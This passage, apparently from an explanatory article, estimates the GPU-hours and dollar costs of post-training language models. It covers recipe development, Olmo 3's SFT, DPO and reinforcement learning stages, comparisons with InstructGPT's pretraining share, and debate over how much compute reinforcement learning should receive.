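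All of this also assumes that the team already knows which method, data and prompts to use. Lambert estimates that developing such a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. Developing Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, took thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models. If the final few runs are the three PPO runs above, development would cost between $4,300 and $43,000. The upper figure is more than the price of 50,000 human labels at $0.67 each.

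Banerjee and colleagues' study of human and synthetic data shows the same pattern on a small scale. Their two synthetic datasets cost $3,193. All their experiments took about 9,650 hours on A40s, an older and cheaper GPU, which would cost more than the datasets at any rental price above $0.33 an hour. In March 2026, Epoch AI similarly found that final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on research compute.

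### What Olmo 3 spent after pretraining

Ettinger and colleagues give one of the few public accounts of what applying a finished recipe costs at a larger scale. With 1,024 H100s, they took 56 days to get from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. At $2 per GPU-hour, reserving the cluster for that time costs $2.75 million. Pretraining, including later stages on selected data and long documents, took about 47 days, and everything after it took about nine.

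Those nine days went roughly like this:

- SFT took two days: 36 hours for the sweep over four learning rates, and about 12 for evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.
- A full sweep of learning rates for DPO needed only 18 hours, on 64 GPUs per job, but an unstable cluster stretched it over several days.
- Reinforcement learning took about five days, of which the team lost at least one to stability problems.

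The sweep made SFT cost four times as much as a single run. The cost of the failures is harder to estimate, because a count of useful FLOP leaves out idle GPUs. If the reinforcement learning used 224 GPUs, the number used in the later extension, one lost day cost about $10,750, more than 50 times as much as the AI-labelled PPO run in the example.

The $2.75 million doesn't include the 21-day extension after the release, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think and cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. It also excludes the work of developing the recipe, which the team did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one.

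### Compared with pretraining

For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, SFT and PPO together took 1.8% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) At the example's rates, the PPO stage would take 3,600 GPU-hours and cost $7,200 today. The compute figures date from 2022 and describe a model that answered without long reasoning.

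The share is much higher for Olmo 3. Pretraining took about 1.04 million GPU-hours, based on the GPU counts in Ettinger and colleagues. The SFT sweep and the 21-day extension add up to 150,000 GPU-hours, or 14% of the pretraining total. Counting all nine days of the reserved cluster as well as the extension gives 32%. The true figure lies between the two, since parts of the cluster were probably idle or running other jobs.

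Reinforcement learning can also be a small part of a recent model's training compute. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) adapted an Nvidia model to eight Indian languages. They record about 35,000 GPU-hours for further pretraining, 17,205 for SFT and 763 for reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. Reinforcement learning was 1.4% of the recorded total.

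The rewards in that low-compute run didn't require an answer in the language of the question. As a side effect, the share of Indian-language extraction questions that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. A separate, unreleased run with a language reward fixed this. The 763 GPU-hours exclude that second run, along with tests, retries and discarded runs, so they understate the compute needed to train a model that both performs well and answers in the language of the question.

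At the other extreme, reinforcement learning can use more compute than pretraining. According to Digital Applied's marketing blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. The post also claims that this is now true at frontier companies in general, but one disclosure isn't enough evidence for that. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. This supports the claim indirectly, because the gains over that period would then have come from later training, but it doesn't show how much compute that training used.

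The best share of compute for reinforcement learning is also unsettled. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and spent the rest of a fixed budget on reinforcement learning. Spending most of the compute on pretraining worked best with small budgets, but the best share for reinforcement learning grew as budgets increased. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a simplified mathematical model, that share rises and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. The first result holds model size fixed, so extra pretraining has diminishing returns. A team with a bigger budget could also train a bigger model, which would probably shift compute back to pretraining.

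### Preference training and reasoning training

Preference training accounts for little of this growth. InstructGPT used its 60 petaflop/s-days to train the model on what people like, whereas Olmo 3's reinforcement learning extension mainly rewarded answers that a program could check, with some general chat mixed in. Olmo 3's preference training was the DPO stage, where a single job took at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or 0.1% of pretraining and about 1% of the extension. The gap was smaller for Cheng and colleagues' Cantonese models, which used 11 to 31 times as many GPU-hours for reasoning as for DPO.

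The comparison with InstructGPT isn't quite fair, because Olmo 3 used DPO, which skips the rollouts that made up much of the work in InstructGPT's PPO. A team that runs PPO on preferences today would use a larger share of its compute on preference training than Olmo 3 did, but it would still generate far fewer tokens than a reasoning run does.

In a talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for groups without large resources, as pretraining had by early 2023. He was describing the whole process, including reasoning. Teaching an existing 8-billion-parameter model a set of preferences is a much smaller job, and a university group using AI labels can afford to do it several times.
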